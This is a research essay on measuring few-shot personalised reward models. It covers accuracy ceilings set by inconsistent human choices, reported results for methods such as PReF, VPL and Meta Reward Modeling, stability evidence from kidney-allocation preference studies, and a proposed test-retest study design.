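Researchers usually judge a few-shot reward model by its accuracy, the share of new comparisons in which the person picked the response the model scored higher. Guessing gives 50%. Even a perfect model would fall short of 100%, because people don't always repeat their own choices.

### The accuracy ceiling

Suppose a user comparing the same two responses repeatedly would pick the short one over the long one 80% of the time. A model does best by always predicting the short response, which makes it right 80% of the time. That 80% is the user's true modal share, the share of answers that would go to their more common choice if they answered an unlimited number of times. The average true modal share over many comparisons is the accuracy ceiling, the highest expected accuracy any model can have. More labels can bring a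 model closer to the ceiling but can't raise it, although a model may exceed it by chance on a small test set.

A model's accuracy therefore understates how well it knows the user. If the true modal share is m on every comparison, and the model identifies the usual choice on a share k of them, its accuracy is

km + (1 − k)(1 − m).

The second term counts the times when the model is wrong about the usual choice but the user happens to depart from it. An accuracy of 65% could mean any of the following:

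| True modal share | Usual choices the model gets right |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 65% |
| 90% | 69% |
| 80% | 75% |
| 70% | 88% |

The table is a simplification, since real models make more of their mistakes on close calls, where the modal share is low.

Inconsistent answers also reduce the measured benefit of personalisation. Suppose a pooled model always predicts the response that most people favour, and 20% of users usually favour the other one. If everyone always makes their usual choice, the pooled model scores 80% and a perfect personalised model scores 100%. If everyone makes their usual choice only 80% of the time, the scores fall to 68% and 80%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 12. In general, the gap is x(2m − 1), where x is the share of users who usually favour the less popular response and m is the probability that a user makes their usual choice.

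### Results on simulated users

The highest reported scores come from simulated users. Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF with VPL, which summarises a user's labels in a latent code, and PAL, which gives each user an ideal point. GPT-4o simulated the users, each with two assigned traits.

| Method | 5 answers | 10 answers | 20 answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PReF | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| VPL | 78% | 80% | 80% |
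| PAL | 56% | 59% | 61% |

The margins of error are about 2 points, so PReF and VPL are level after five answers. VPL stops improving after ten.

It is unclear what these percentages measure, because the paper calls them AUC in its text and win rates in the table's caption. AUC here is the chance that the model gives a higher probability of "A wins" to a random pair that A won than to a random pair that A lost. A win rate is the share of comparisons in which the user prefers the personalised response to the original model's response. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and a response no better than the original gives a win rate of 50%, but a score of 83% means something different on each measure. The figures are safer for comparing the three methods than for judging how well any of them would serve a person.

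Shenfeld and colleagues also report win rates for PRISM users. PReF's responses beat unpersonalised ones 76.7% of the time after five answers and 80.2% after ten. Responses based on instructions that the participants had written for a chatbot won only 61.9% of the time. However, language models had extended the PRISM labels by answering in the participants' place, and a language model also judged the winners. The comparison may therefore favour PReF, because it learned from simulated answers while the instructions came from real people.

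Simulated users are probably easier to predict than people. A character instructed only to like concise, formal answers has two simple tastes that are likely to show in most of its choices. It doesn't get tired or distracted, so the ceiling on accuracy in predicting its choices could be close to 100%. Good results in simulation show that a method can recover simple, steady tastes from a few labels, but not whether people's tastes are simple and steady.

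### A trial with 28 volunteers

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF on 28 volunteers, who chose between two responses to each of 30 prompts. PReF used the first 15 choices to fit each volunteer's weights. In the last 15, one response was GPT-4o's default answer and the other was a version of it adapted to those weights. The volunteers didn't know the task had two parts. They preferred the adapted version 67% of the time, with a 95% interval of 57.4 to 76.6%.

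This is a win rate, so it can't be compared directly with the accuracies below, but inconsistency limits it too. If volunteers picked their usual favourite 80% of the time, a 67% win rate would mean the adapted version was their usual favourite in 78% of pairs.

The interval is about twice as wide as it would be for 420 independent choices, probably because PReF helped some volunteers much more than others.

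The trial shows that people liked the adapted responses, but it doesn't isolate the effect of personalisation. PReF may have made changes that most people would welcome, such as cutting padding. This is plausible because people's own ratings added little in PRISM-X. The researchers could have tested for it by showing each volunteer some responses adapted to somebody else's weights.

### Predicting real people's choices

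Larger tests use choices that people made while talking to chatbots. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* tests its written personas on users of Chatbot Arena and PRISM. It compares them with two models that know nothing about the user. One is an ordinary language model that reads both responses and predicts the better one. The other is a reward model trained on tens of thousands of pooled labels from the same sources. These are the results with Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model in the main tests:

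| Model | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language model, not personalised | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Language model with persona and past choices | 62.0% | 57.0% |
| Pooled reward model, not personalised | 71.5% | 63.5% |
| Pooled reward model with persona | 72.2% | 64.0% |

How useful personalisation looks depends on the baseline. It raises the language model's accuracy by 5.3 and 2.6 points, but leaves it far less accurate than the pooled reward model. Adding a persona to the pooled model gains less than a point, well within the margin of error, and sometimes lowered accuracy with smaller Llama models. A developer with plenty of labels from other users would have gained much more by training on those labels than by adding personas.

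Accuracy also depends on how many labels the user has given. On Chatbot Arena, the personalised language model overtook the unpersonalised one with five labels from the user, and gained about 0.8 points for each further label, up to 15. Part of that trend may come from differences in which users were tested, because the result for each number of labels includes only users who had given at least that many.

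The personas contain a modest amount of information about their users. PRISM participants described in a sentence or two what they wanted from a chatbot. GPT-4o mini judged that the personas from the 70B model strongly matched these statements 56% of the time, but it also found a match 46 to 47% of the time when the statement came from another participant chosen at random.

All these accuracies are low partly because of how the researchers chose the test pairs. They selected prompts that seemed suited to personalisation, then kept only pairs on which five language-model judges disagreed. This removes easy pairs that everyone would answer alike. It probably also lowers the highest accuracy a model could reach, because people are less consistent on close calls. That maximum is unknown because nobody asked these users the same question twice.

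### How much Meta Reward Modeling adds

Cai and colleagues tested Meta Reward Modeling, which learns starting weights that adapt quickly to a new user, on PRISM and a set of Reddit summaries. They did not filter PRISM for disagreement between judges, and SynthesizeMe with an 8B Llama model scored about 64% on their version, compared with 55% on the filtered pairs.

For new PRISM users, the system adapted to about three conversations each. For new Reddit users, it had 50 labels each, far more than a chatbot user is likely to give. The table shows accuracy for these new users, averaged over 20 random divisions of the data:

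| Method | PRISM | Reddit summaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled Bradley-Terry model, not personalised | 64.2% | 67.8% |
| VPL | 64.0% | 67.7% |
| PAL | 61.4% | 65.9% |
| SynthesizeMe with a fine-tuned reward model | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, older features | 64.9% | 69.0% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, newer features | 65.2% | 69.6% |

VPL scored about 80% on simulated users, but on real users it did no better than a model that ignores who is asking. Meta Reward Modeling leads the competing methods by 1 point on PRISM and 1.8 on Reddit. That comparison favors Meta Reward Modeling, because its best version uses features from a newer pretrained reward model, while most of the competing methods used an older one. With the older features, its lead is 0.7 points on PRISM and 1.2 on Reddit.

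Cai and colleagues also varied the number of labels per new user. Every method they tested became steadily more accurate with more labels, and Meta Reward Modeling stayed ahead, especially when labels were very scarce.

Another of their tests suggests that the personal weights contribute little. Accuracy improved only slightly when they went from one base reward function to two, and not at all beyond that, even though a model with one base function can barely adapt to personal taste. A user's weight in that model can scale or reverse all the scores, but it can't change the balance between two qualities such as brevity and warmth.

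The average could hide users whom the model serves badly. Among new PRISM users, accuracy averaged 37.9% for the tenth whom the model predicted least accurately, which is worse than guessing. It averaged 43.9% for the lowest fifth and 53.2% for the lowest half. Cai and colleagues treat these as users whose preferences are hard to learn.

Chance alone could produce figures like these. If each user had ten test pairs and the model had the same 65% chance of being right on every pair for every user, accuracy would average 37% for the lowest-scoring tenth of users, 44% for the lowest fifth and 53% for the lowest half. Finding out whether any users really are hard to predict would require choosing the worst-served users on one set of answers and measuring their accuracy on another.

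### When swapping users makes no difference

In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) tested the personal part of several models by giving each user the parameters fitted to somebody else. The task was to explain why a product or place would suit a particular person. A language model wrote 64 candidate explanations using a summary of the person's tastes, and each method selected one. They scored each selection by its overlap with an explanation based on the person's own review.

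They compared the established methods with a small ranking model that uses the same summary but no preference labels. This model learned from other texts which candidates tend to overlap most with what people write.

| Method | Preference labels from the user | Amazon | Yelp | Google |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New ranking model | None | 0.264 | 0.191 | 0.169 |
| VPL | Yes | 0.263 | 0.192 | 0.170 |
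| PReF | Yes | 0.260 | 0.179 | 0.153 |
| GPO, which reads the user's labelled examples | Yes | 0.269 | 0.196 | 0.174 |

The ranking model matched VPL, the strongest method in the paper's reward factorisation group, and beat PReF. GPO scored slightly higher than all of them. When the researchers swapped users, the score of every trained method changed by at most 0.0008, so almost nothing these methods had learned was specific to the user.

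Ma and colleagues explain that the summary had already shaped all 64 candidates, which left little personalisation for the selection stage. That may not hold for a new chatbot user who has no profile. The labels were also artificial, because nobody chose between two responses. The researchers counted whichever candidate overlapped more with the person's text as preferred. The result therefore doesn't show that real choices are uninformative, but the swap is an easy test to run, and other studies of personalisation could copy it.

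### Test pairs with a known right answer

Another way to test personalisation is to write response pairs in which the right answer is known. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) started with 2,830 questions, each from a different person, and a list of the points each person wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that covered those points and another that avoided them. A reward model is correct if it scores the first response higher.

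The most accurate model tested was Gemini 3 Flash itself, at 72.4 to 75.9% across three subject areas. It reached 97.8 to 99.1% when the researchers gave it the person's list.

The best score is below 76% partly because the standard test withholds all information about the user. The test therefore measures how well a general sense of quality predicts personal requirements. Ma and colleagues attribute the better-than-chance results to overlap between the two, since many people want clear, practical advice. The rejected responses were also somewhat worse in general, with human raters giving them 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the chosen ones.

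Giving reward models the user's past questions did not reliably make them more accurate. General reward models became less accurate when given the raw history, perhaps because they had not been trained to use it. Reward models fine-tuned from an 8B Llama model improved in 12 of 15 comparisons, but their accuracy never exceeded 71%.

The 97.8 to 99.1% shows that a model can detect whether a response covers a list of points, but it is not a ceiling on how accurately a model could predict human choices. The people who asked the questions never chose between the two responses. They might sometimes have preferred the one that missed their points, or changed their minds on a second look.

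### Estimating a real ceiling

To estimate the ceiling for human choices, researchers need both a model's accuracy and a retest on similar pairs, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports both. Its model predicts whether people prefer a chatbot response that draws on their personal information. On 291 pairs where participants called one response "much better", the model was right 72.8% of the time, compared with 55% for always predicting the response without personal information. In the three-day retest, people repeated 73.9% of such choices.

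The paper describes the model as approaching this test-retest consistency, which might suggest that there was almost nothing left to gain. But repeat agreement is usually lower than the ceiling. Two answers can disagree because either of them departs from the person's usual choice, whereas an ideal model always predicts the usual choice and misses only when the one answer it is predicting departs from it. With repeat agreement of 73.9%, the earlier limits on the average modal share become

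73.9% ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √0.478)/2 = 84.6%.

The model could be about 1 point below the ceiling or about 12 points below it.

The true range is wider, because only ten people took part in the retest. Even if their answers were independent, the interval for repeat agreement would be 60 to 84%, so the ceiling could be anywhere from 60 to 91%.

Counting ties as mismatches could also have lowered the estimate. If four of the 12 mismatches were ties, people who named a winner both times picked the same one in 34 of 42 cases, or 81%. The ceiling for such choices would then be between 81% and 89%.

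Testing only on strong preferences also undermines the formula's assumption that the first and second answers are equally reliable, because the researchers selected pairs whose first answer was strong. Suppose the first answers match people's usual choices 90% of the time and the second answers do so 80% of the time. The two would agree in 74% of cases (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), as in the study, but the ceiling for predicting the first answers would be 90%.

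The researchers also fitted one set of weights to many participants and tested it on others, rather than fitting a reward model to each user. The model was never trained on the choices of the people whose answers it predicted, so it can't adapt when two people want different things from otherwise similar responses. The gap between its accuracy and the ceiling therefore includes differences in taste that it couldn't learn, as well as any other weakness in the model.

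The ceiling is an average, and some choices are much more predictable than others. On the quarter of pairs where the model was most confident, it was right 88.8% of the time. Accuracy was about 79% on the next quarter and just over 60% on the remaining half. An assistant could act on the confident predictions and ask the user about the other pairs, although the user may have no steady preference on some of them.

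### What accuracy can hide

A reward model can keep its accuracy even when many of its training labels are wrong. Wu, whose participants rarely noticed when their choices had been swapped, also trained reward models on deliberately corrupted labels. As the corruption increased, accuracy hardly changed, but the reward margin (the average difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses) shrank.

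The Bradley-Terry model explains how this can happen. Suppose people choose the better of two responses 90% of the time, and someone then reverses a random share of the training labels. With plenty of data, the fitted score difference is the natural logarithm of the odds in the corrupted labels:

| Labels reversed | Training labels that favour the better response | Fitted score difference | Accuracy on uncorrupted labels |
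| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90% | 2.20 | 90% |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | 90% |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 90% |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | 90% |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 | 90% |

Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would not notice the score difference shrinking. Because the better response scores higher until half the labels are wrong, accuracy stays at 90% while the score difference falls by 85%.

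The smaller margin still matters. The model now predicts a 58% chance for a choice that people make 90% of the time, so it is badly underconfident. When the system picks the best of many responses, small errors in the scores can outweigh a margin of 0.32 but would rarely outweigh one of 2.20. If training balances the reward against another goal, such as staying close to the original chatbot, a smaller margin also has less influence on the result.

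The tests by Ma, Gao and colleagues also suggest that a reward model's accuracy is a poor predictor of how useful it will be. They used six reward models to select responses and to train a small chatbot, and the model with the lowest accuracy on their benchmark came second in both tasks. The rank correlation between accuracy and the quality of the final responses was 0.26 for selection and 0.37 for training. These correlations were higher than for the older benchmarks they tried, but with only six models, they could easily be due to chance.

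Random mistakes are much less likely to cancel out in ten labels from one user. Suppose a user prefers the shorter response 90% of the time, and 30% of their labels are reversed. If length is the only thing that matters, ten labels point to the wrong preference 8% of the time and split evenly 14% of the time. Average accuracy in predicting the user's uncorrupted choices falls from 90% to 78%. With 100 labels, the chance of fitting the wrong preference is below 0.1%.

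## Whether models fitted to the same person in different sessions agree

If a model fitted to ten labels can learn the wrong preference, a second model fitted to ten new labels from the same user may well predict different choices. Model agreement is the share of new comparisons on which both models predict the same choice. The best data on it come from the two kidney-transplant studies, where each session produced about 60 labels.

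### Agreement within and between people

Boerstler and colleagues fitted a logistic regression and a random forest to each session. Logistic regression gives each feature a weight, as the Bradley-Terry model does. A random forest combines many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the patients, so it can capture rules that a sum of weights can't. Each model then predicted the choice for every possible pairing of patients (5.76 million in the second study). The researchers did the same for pairs of different people, and for an artificial responder that always followed one rule.

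| Models compared | First study, random forest | First study, logistic | Second study, random forest | Second study, logistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same person, different sessions | 80.9% | 84.8% | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| Different people | 75.2% | 79.9% | 73.4% | 77.7% |
| Artificial responder, different sessions | 88.3% | 90.3% | 88.6% | 89.3% |

Models fitted to the same person in different sessions agreed only 5 or 6 percentage points more often than models fitted to different people, but the true gap is probably wider. The models of different people used all of each person's sessions, up to 600 labels, while the models of the same person used one session of 60 labels each. Extra labels reduce a model's error, which tends to raise agreement. In the second study, the random forests for the two most similar people agreed on 96.1% of comparisons, whereas the highest agreement between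 one person's session models was 89.6%. With 60 labels each, models of different people would probably have agreed less often.

### What the artificial responder controls for

In the second study, the artificial responder gave the kidney to whichever patient had waited longer. Ties went to the patient with more elderly dependents, then to the one who would gain more years of life, and so on through the remaining features. Boerstler and colleagues applied this rule to the comparisons each participant had seen and fitted models to the answers.

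Random forests fitted to different sessions agreed on only 88.6% of comparisons, even though the rule behind the answers never changed. Each session contained different random patients, and 60 answers don't fully determine the rule. Models fitted to a perfectly consistent person in different sessions would therefore also agree on well under 100% of comparisons.

Real participants scored 7 to 9 points lower than the artificial responder with random forests, and 5 to 7 points lower with logistic regression. Boerstler and colleagues take this as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. However, the artificial responder is a demanding baseline because it never makes a random choice. Someone whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry model would make some random choices, which would make the models from different sessions disagree even if the person's weights never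 changed.

A rough calculation shows how much random error would be needed. If each model mispredicts a share e of the responder's usual choices, and the two models' mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

1 − 2e(1 − e).

Agreement of 88.6% then implies that e is about 6% for the artificial responder, and agreement of 79.6% implies that it is about 12% for a real person. Random error in people's answers could explain the whole gap if it doubled the models' error rate. This is plausible because people departed from their usual choice more than 10% of the time on contested comparisons. But Boerstler and colleagues did not simulate a responder with fixed weights and random error, so the size of this effect is unknown.

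Boerstler and colleagues checked whether the training procedure itself was unstable. They reshuffled each person's data 30 times, trained a model each time, and compared the best model with others that were 4 to 6% less accurate. These models agreed on 90 to 98% of comparisons. The reshuffled training sets drew on the same answers, though, so this check doesn't show how much two separate sets of 60 labels would differ by chance.

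Economists have a more suitable test for preference reversals between choosing and pricing. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) works out which combinations of results stable preferences could produce when answers are noisy, and rejects stability only if the observed results fall outside that range. In a dataset of 323 experiments, choices looked largely consistent with stable preferences given the average preference in each population, but often looked inconsistent once the analysis also used each person's own stated price. A similar test for the kidney answers would compare them with the range of answers that noisy people with stable preferences could give, rather than with those of someone who follows a rule perfectly.

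### From sixty labels to ten

Each session's model was fitted to 60 labels, far more than few-shot methods use. In the second kidney study, a fifth of those labels came from the same six comparisons in every session, which probably made the models more alike.

We can estimate what would happen with fewer labels. Suppose the two models' score differences are normally distributed around zero and have a correlation of c across new comparisons. The models then predict the same choice with probability

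1 − arccos(c)/π.

The 82.7% agreement for logistic regression in the second study corresponds to a correlation, c, of 0.86. If each model's weights equal the person's true weights plus independent error, then c = 1/(1 + v), where v is the variance caused by error divided by the variance caused by the true weights. This gives a v of 0.17. Because v is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, it would be about six times as large with ten labels.

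| Labels per session | Agreement if v is all estimation error | Agreement if half of v is real change between sessions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 83% | 83% |
| 20 | 73% | 77% |
| 10 | 67% | 72% |
| 5 | 61% | 66% |

Asking fewer questions lowers agreement less if people's preferences really change between sessions, because it doesn't make those changes larger. The table applies to models fitted from scratch. Methods that learn from other users could produce models that agree more often.

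### Does agreement fall over time?

Keswani and colleagues fitted a logistic model to each session from 404 people and compared the models' predictions on 10,000 random pairs of patients. They corrected for chance with a formula similar to Cohen's kappa:

model stability = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Expected agreement is how often the models would match if each guessed independently, picking patient A as often as it does now. If both models pick A half the time, expected agreement is 50%, and observed agreement of 80% gives a score of 0.60. If both pick A 70% of the time, expected agreement rises to 58% and the same observed agreement gives a score of 0.52. The correction doesn't remove agreement that comes from widely shared values, such as preferring to save more years of life. Models of two strangers that agreed on 74% of comparisons would still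 score about 0.48 if expected agreement were 50%.

Scores were slightly lower when more time had passed between the sessions (rank correlation −0.12). This is the best evidence in either study that people's preferences changed. Every session had about the same number of labels, so estimation error should not increase with the gap.

The 132 people who completed all five sessions supplied about half of the possible session pairs, so the pairs aren't independent. Even with only one pair per participant, a correlation of −0.12 would be unlikely to arise by chance (p ≈ 0.02). But the effect is small, as time explains only about 1.4% of the variation in the ranks. The sessions also spanned a short period. According to Keswani and colleagues, consecutive sessions were about two days apart on average, and people who completed all five took a little over eight days.

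Because agreement depends so little on the time between sessions, most of the disagreement must already exist between sessions a couple of days apart. Estimation error could cause it, and so could day-to-day changes in mood with no lasting trend. Comparing models fitted to separate halves of one session would help distinguish these explanations, but neither study reports such a comparison.

### Four groups of participants

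Keswani and colleagues divided people at the median on two measures: how consistently they answered repeated comparisons, and how well their session models agreed. For each of the four resulting groups, they suggest a way in which people's decisions might change:

| Answers | Models | People | Suggested pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Start with few features and rely more and more on the most important one |
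| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Start with more features, then narrow down in the same way |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Keep using many features, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Keep using many features but change how much each one counts |

Keswani and colleagues measured how many features a person relied on by calculating the entropy of the features' importance in each session's model. Entropy is 0 if one feature determines everything and 2.08 if all eight count equally. In both groups with stable answers, it fell modestly from session to session (correlations of −0.23 and −0.19). The researchers suggest that these people may have simplified because they were tired, or that their preferences may have settled with practice. A developer should favour the earlier answers in the first case and the later ones in the second, but can't tell from the choices alone which explanation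 is right.

In the least stable group, the reported correlation between session number and "model shift" is 0.74. This is weaker evidence that people changed their weights than it appears, because model shift is a running total of squared changes in feature importance and so cannot fall. Estimation error alone would make it rise steadily, even if a person's weights never changed.

Frequent random answers could also explain the group's other characteristics. They would make repeated answers less consistent and session models less alike, and would lead the models to give some weight to features the person doesn't care about. People in this group also answered faster than those with unstable answers but stable models, which may mean they thought less about each choice.

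Sorting people by a noisy measure can also create groups that differ only by chance. Suppose 400 people all give their usual answer 85% of the time, and each answers six comparisons six times. Splitting them at the median would still produce a "stable" half whose average modal share is about 9 points higher than the "unstable" half's. The real participants probably did differ in consistency, since the two stability measures had a rank correlation of 0.65, but part of that correlation arises because the repeated answers were also among the labels used to fit the models.

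The number of sessions might also affect the grouping. The published formula for a person's overall model stability adds up the scores for each pair of consecutive sessions, so someone with three sessions has two scores and someone with five has four. Unless the researchers adjusted for this, people with fewer sessions were more likely to end up in a group with unstable models.

### Prediction errors and how they grow

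Keswani and colleagues also trained neural networks on 80% of each person's answers and tested them on the rest. For the Bradley-Terry version, the average error rate was 0.16 higher in the least stable group than in the most stable one. This gap could occur even if nobody's preferences changed, because the maximum accuracy a model can reach is lower for people who contradict themselves more often.

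To look for change over time, the researchers trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones. In three of four tests on the least stable group, errors grew significantly with the number of questions since training. In the fourth, which used the model trained on the second session, the increase was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

An additional analysis by Keswani and colleagues shows how large the increases were, both for the Bradley-Terry networks and for ordinary neural networks that predict the choice directly. If their regressions use natural logarithms, the error rate changed by the following number of percentage points each time the number of questions since training doubled:

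| Training session | Bradley-Terry, most stable group | Bradley-Terry, least stable group | Ordinary network, most stable group | Ordinary network, least stable group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +0.4 | +0.8 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| 2 | +0.8 | +0.2 | +1.3 | +0.8 |
| 3 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| 4 | +0.1 | +1.6 | +0.7 | +2.7 |

At these rates, the errors of a Bradley-Terry model trained on the first session would rise by about 4 points between the 10th and the 240th later question in the least stable group, and by about 2 points in the most stable group. Both increases are small next to the 16-point gap between the groups. In most of the tests, errors also grew in the most stable group, sometimes faster than in the least stable one. Accuracy therefore seems to fall somewhat over time, even for people with stable answers.

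Another problem with the comparison between groups is that the researchers used later sessions to decide who was unstable. Someone whose answers in the third session happened to differ from those in the first was more likely to be put in the least stable group, and their first-session model was also more likely to predict the third session badly. The researchers could have avoided this by using only early sessions to group people and only later ones to measure the growth in errors.

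### From kidney patients to chatbot responses

The kidney studies describe each patient with four to eight known features, so a model has few weights to estimate. Most people also agree on the direction of many of these weights; for example, few would favour a patient for gaining fewer years of life. The relevant features of chatbot responses are harder to identify, and people may want opposite things, such as long or short answers. Models of the same user could therefore agree less often than the kidney models did, and models of different users could differ more.

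People's preferences for chatbot responses may also change for reasons that don't arise with imaginary patients. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), participants often revised their ratings of a chatbot's answers, particularly for accuracy and relevance, after acting on them. Someone who followed a neat but incomplete recipe might reasonably prefer more detail next time. The assistant can also affect its users. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked language models for advice over five days, and those with personalised models differed in their attitudes and behaviour around seeking advice and sharing information.

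No published study appears to have refitted a reward model for chatbot responses to the same users at a later date. Even for the kidney choices, Keswani and colleagues did not fine-tune a language model for each session, because one person's answers from a single session were too few for useful accuracy. Shenfeld and colleagues did not refit their volunteers' weights later.

PRISM-X is the longest follow-up, at two years. Kirk and colleagues showed returning participants what they had written in 2023 about how they wanted an AI to behave, and 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Nearly half still edited it when given the chance, but the edits were small on average. Agreeing with a general statement is easier than making the same choice twice between two particular responses, so the 92% is weak evidence that models fitted in 2023 and 2025 would agree.

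*DRACULA* (2026) retested eighteen people, who again selected the actions they wanted an AI research assistant to take on four of their earlier requests. Their new selections matched their original ones with an F1 score of 0.672, where 1 would be a perfect match. GPT-5 scored 0.664 when it predicted the original selections from each user's history. Although these averages are similar, GPT-5 did poorly on some people whose selections were stable. No new model was fitted to the new selections, so the retest measures the users' consistency, not agreement between models.

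The closest evidence comes from refitting a model to different divisions of the same data. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) split each user's weights into a part shared by everyone and a personal part. They refitted the model to five different training sets from Community Alignment, a large collection of preference labels from five countries, and compared the fits using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The average similarity was 0.86 both for individual users' weights and for the shared part alone. The users' models were similar across fits because they all closely resembled the shared model.

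Removing the personal part of the model changed accuracy on new Community Alignment comparisons by less than 0.1 percentage points. For new users, Eldagla and colleagues kept the shared part fixed and fitted only the personal part, using 5, 10, 25 or 50 labels. Accuracy averaged 65.4 to 66.3%, compared with 66.6% for the shared model alone. Two such models fitted to one user in different months could agree on most comparisons because they have the same shared part, without having learned anything about that user's individual taste.

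Their method can detect personal preferences if they are strong enough. When the researchers added an artificial preference to PRISM, with half the users favouring one direction and half the opposite, accuracy rose from 54% to 83% with 15 pairs per user. They accept that real users may have weaker preferences, or ones their model can't represent.

Another test by Eldagla and colleagues shows that how closely two models agree can depend on whether researchers compare their weights or their predictions. They split 941 users into two halves and fitted a shared model to each. The models' weights had a cosine similarity of only 0.37, but their scores for new comparisons had a correlation of 0.92. If those scores are roughly normal and centred on zero, the models would predict the same choice about 87% of the time.

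## What a test-retest study of personalised reward models must include

To measure how stable few-shot personalisation is, researchers would have to ask people about the same chatbot responses more than once and refit each person's model to the new answers. Keswani and colleagues' kidney study came closest. It showed six comparisons twice in every session and fitted a model to each session. A study of chatbot responses should also vary the wording and format, and include simulated users who make realistic errors.

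In the design below, each user attends two sessions of about an hour. A randomly chosen half return after three days and the rest after four weeks. Both sessions have the same mix of questions:

| Questions | Comparisons per session | What they test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eight pairs shown twice, and twice again in the other session | 16 | Whether users answer at random or change their preferences between sessions |
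| Two sets of ten new pairs | 20 | Whether the fitted model depends on which pairs the user happened to see |
| Four of the new pairs again, with a reworded question | 4 | Whether wording changes the answer |
| Four other new pairs again, as ratings of single responses | 4 | Whether format changes the answer |

In four of the eight repeated pairs, the two responses switch sides the second time they are shown. Suppose users click the left response whatever it says on a share h of pairs, and contradict themselves on 18% of the rest. Switching sides reverses every answer in the first group, so the disagreement rate is 0.18(1 − h) for unswapped pairs and 0.18(1 − h) + h for swapped pairs. The difference between the two rates is h.

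The unchanged repeats serve as a baseline for the reworded and reformatted questions. Liang, Glover and Hawkins (2026) used such a baseline in *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking*. They had people judge the importance of ten life values twice within minutes. Some people saw the same descriptions both times, while others saw them reworded, such as "hedonism" the first time and "pleasure, enjoying life, self-indulgent" the second. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) recommends having two experts confirm that different wordings are equivalent before collecting any data.

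Each model needs new pairs because two models fitted to the same ten pairs might agree only because they have the same gaps. *Beyond classical metrics*, an article on reliability in psychophysiology, distinguishes consistency across parallel sets of items from consistency over time. Comparing the two models from one session tests consistency across sets, and comparing models from different sessions tests both kinds at once.

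### Separating error from change

Showing each pair twice in a session lets researchers estimate how often people make random errors. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*, do this with a "true and error" model, which assumes that a person has one true preference per pair throughout a session but sometimes gives the opposite answer by mistake. The true preference may change between sessions.

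If the error rate is e, two answers in the same session differ when exactly one of them is an error, which has probability

2e(1 − e).

If users contradict themselves on 18% of repeated pairs within a session, the error rate per answer is 10%, because 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

Now suppose that answers from different sessions disagree 26% of the time. If a user's true preference hasn't changed, the two answers still differ 18% of the time. If it has changed, they differ 82% of the time, since they match only when exactly one is an error. If c is the share of preferences that changed,

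0.26 = 0.18(1 − c) + 0.82c,

which gives c = 0.08/0.64, or 12.5%. In general, if W is the disagreement rate within sessions and B the rate between them,

c = (B − W) / (1 − 2W).

The same formula works for the reworded questions. If 26% of answers change when a question is reworded, compared with 18% when it is repeated verbatim, the new wording reversed 12.5% of true preferences.

"True" here means the answer a person would give more often than not during that session, so a preference they constructed on the spot counts as true if it lasts an hour. Someone with no preference has an error rate of 50%, and we can't tell from the model whether their preference changed.

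Birnbaum and Bahra show with invented examples why the pattern of answers matters as well as the total. Two people each face 20 sessions with two similar choices, and in each choice one bet is clearly better than the other:

| Person | Sessions with the worse bet chosen twice | Once | Never | Share of all choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jane | 2 | 9 | 9 | 33% |
| Joe | 4 | 4 | 12 | 30% |

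Jane contradicts herself in nine sessions, which implies an error rate of 34%. At that rate, someone who always preferred the better bet would still pick the worse one both times in about two sessions, as Jane did. Joe contradicts himself in only four sessions, so his error rate is about 11%. But he picks the worse bet both times in four other sessions, which errors alone would almost never produce. The model's estimate is that he really preferred the worse bet in about a quarter of sessions.

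### When the calculation goes wrong

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, so the first answer must not influence the second. If users remember their first answer and repeat it, the estimated error rate will be too low and the estimated amount of change too high. Suppose nobody's preferences change and the true disagreement rate is 18%, but users repeat a third of their answers from memory within a session. The observed rate within sessions is then 12%. If users have forgotten those answers by the next session, the rate between sessions is still 18%, and the formula incorrectly gives 8% as the share of preferences that changed.

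In their second experiment, Birnbaum and Bahra put at least 107 other questions between two showings of the same choice. That would be impractical with chatbot responses, because people in Broukhim and colleagues' study took 79 seconds on average to read and rate each pair, and at that rate 107 pairs would take over two hours. The design above has room for about 20 questions between showings, which would take about 26 minutes. Researchers can vary this gap and see whether answers given closer together match more often, which would suggest that people remember their earlier answers.

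People can also remember a strategy without remembering any particular pair. *Time-Preference Tests Fail to Predict Behavior Related to Self-control* retested people immediately and after a month. One kind of test was more reliable than the others when repeated immediately, and the article suggests that its strategy may have been easier to remember and reuse. Similarly, a chatbot user who decides to pick the shorter response throughout a session would look very consistent within that session.

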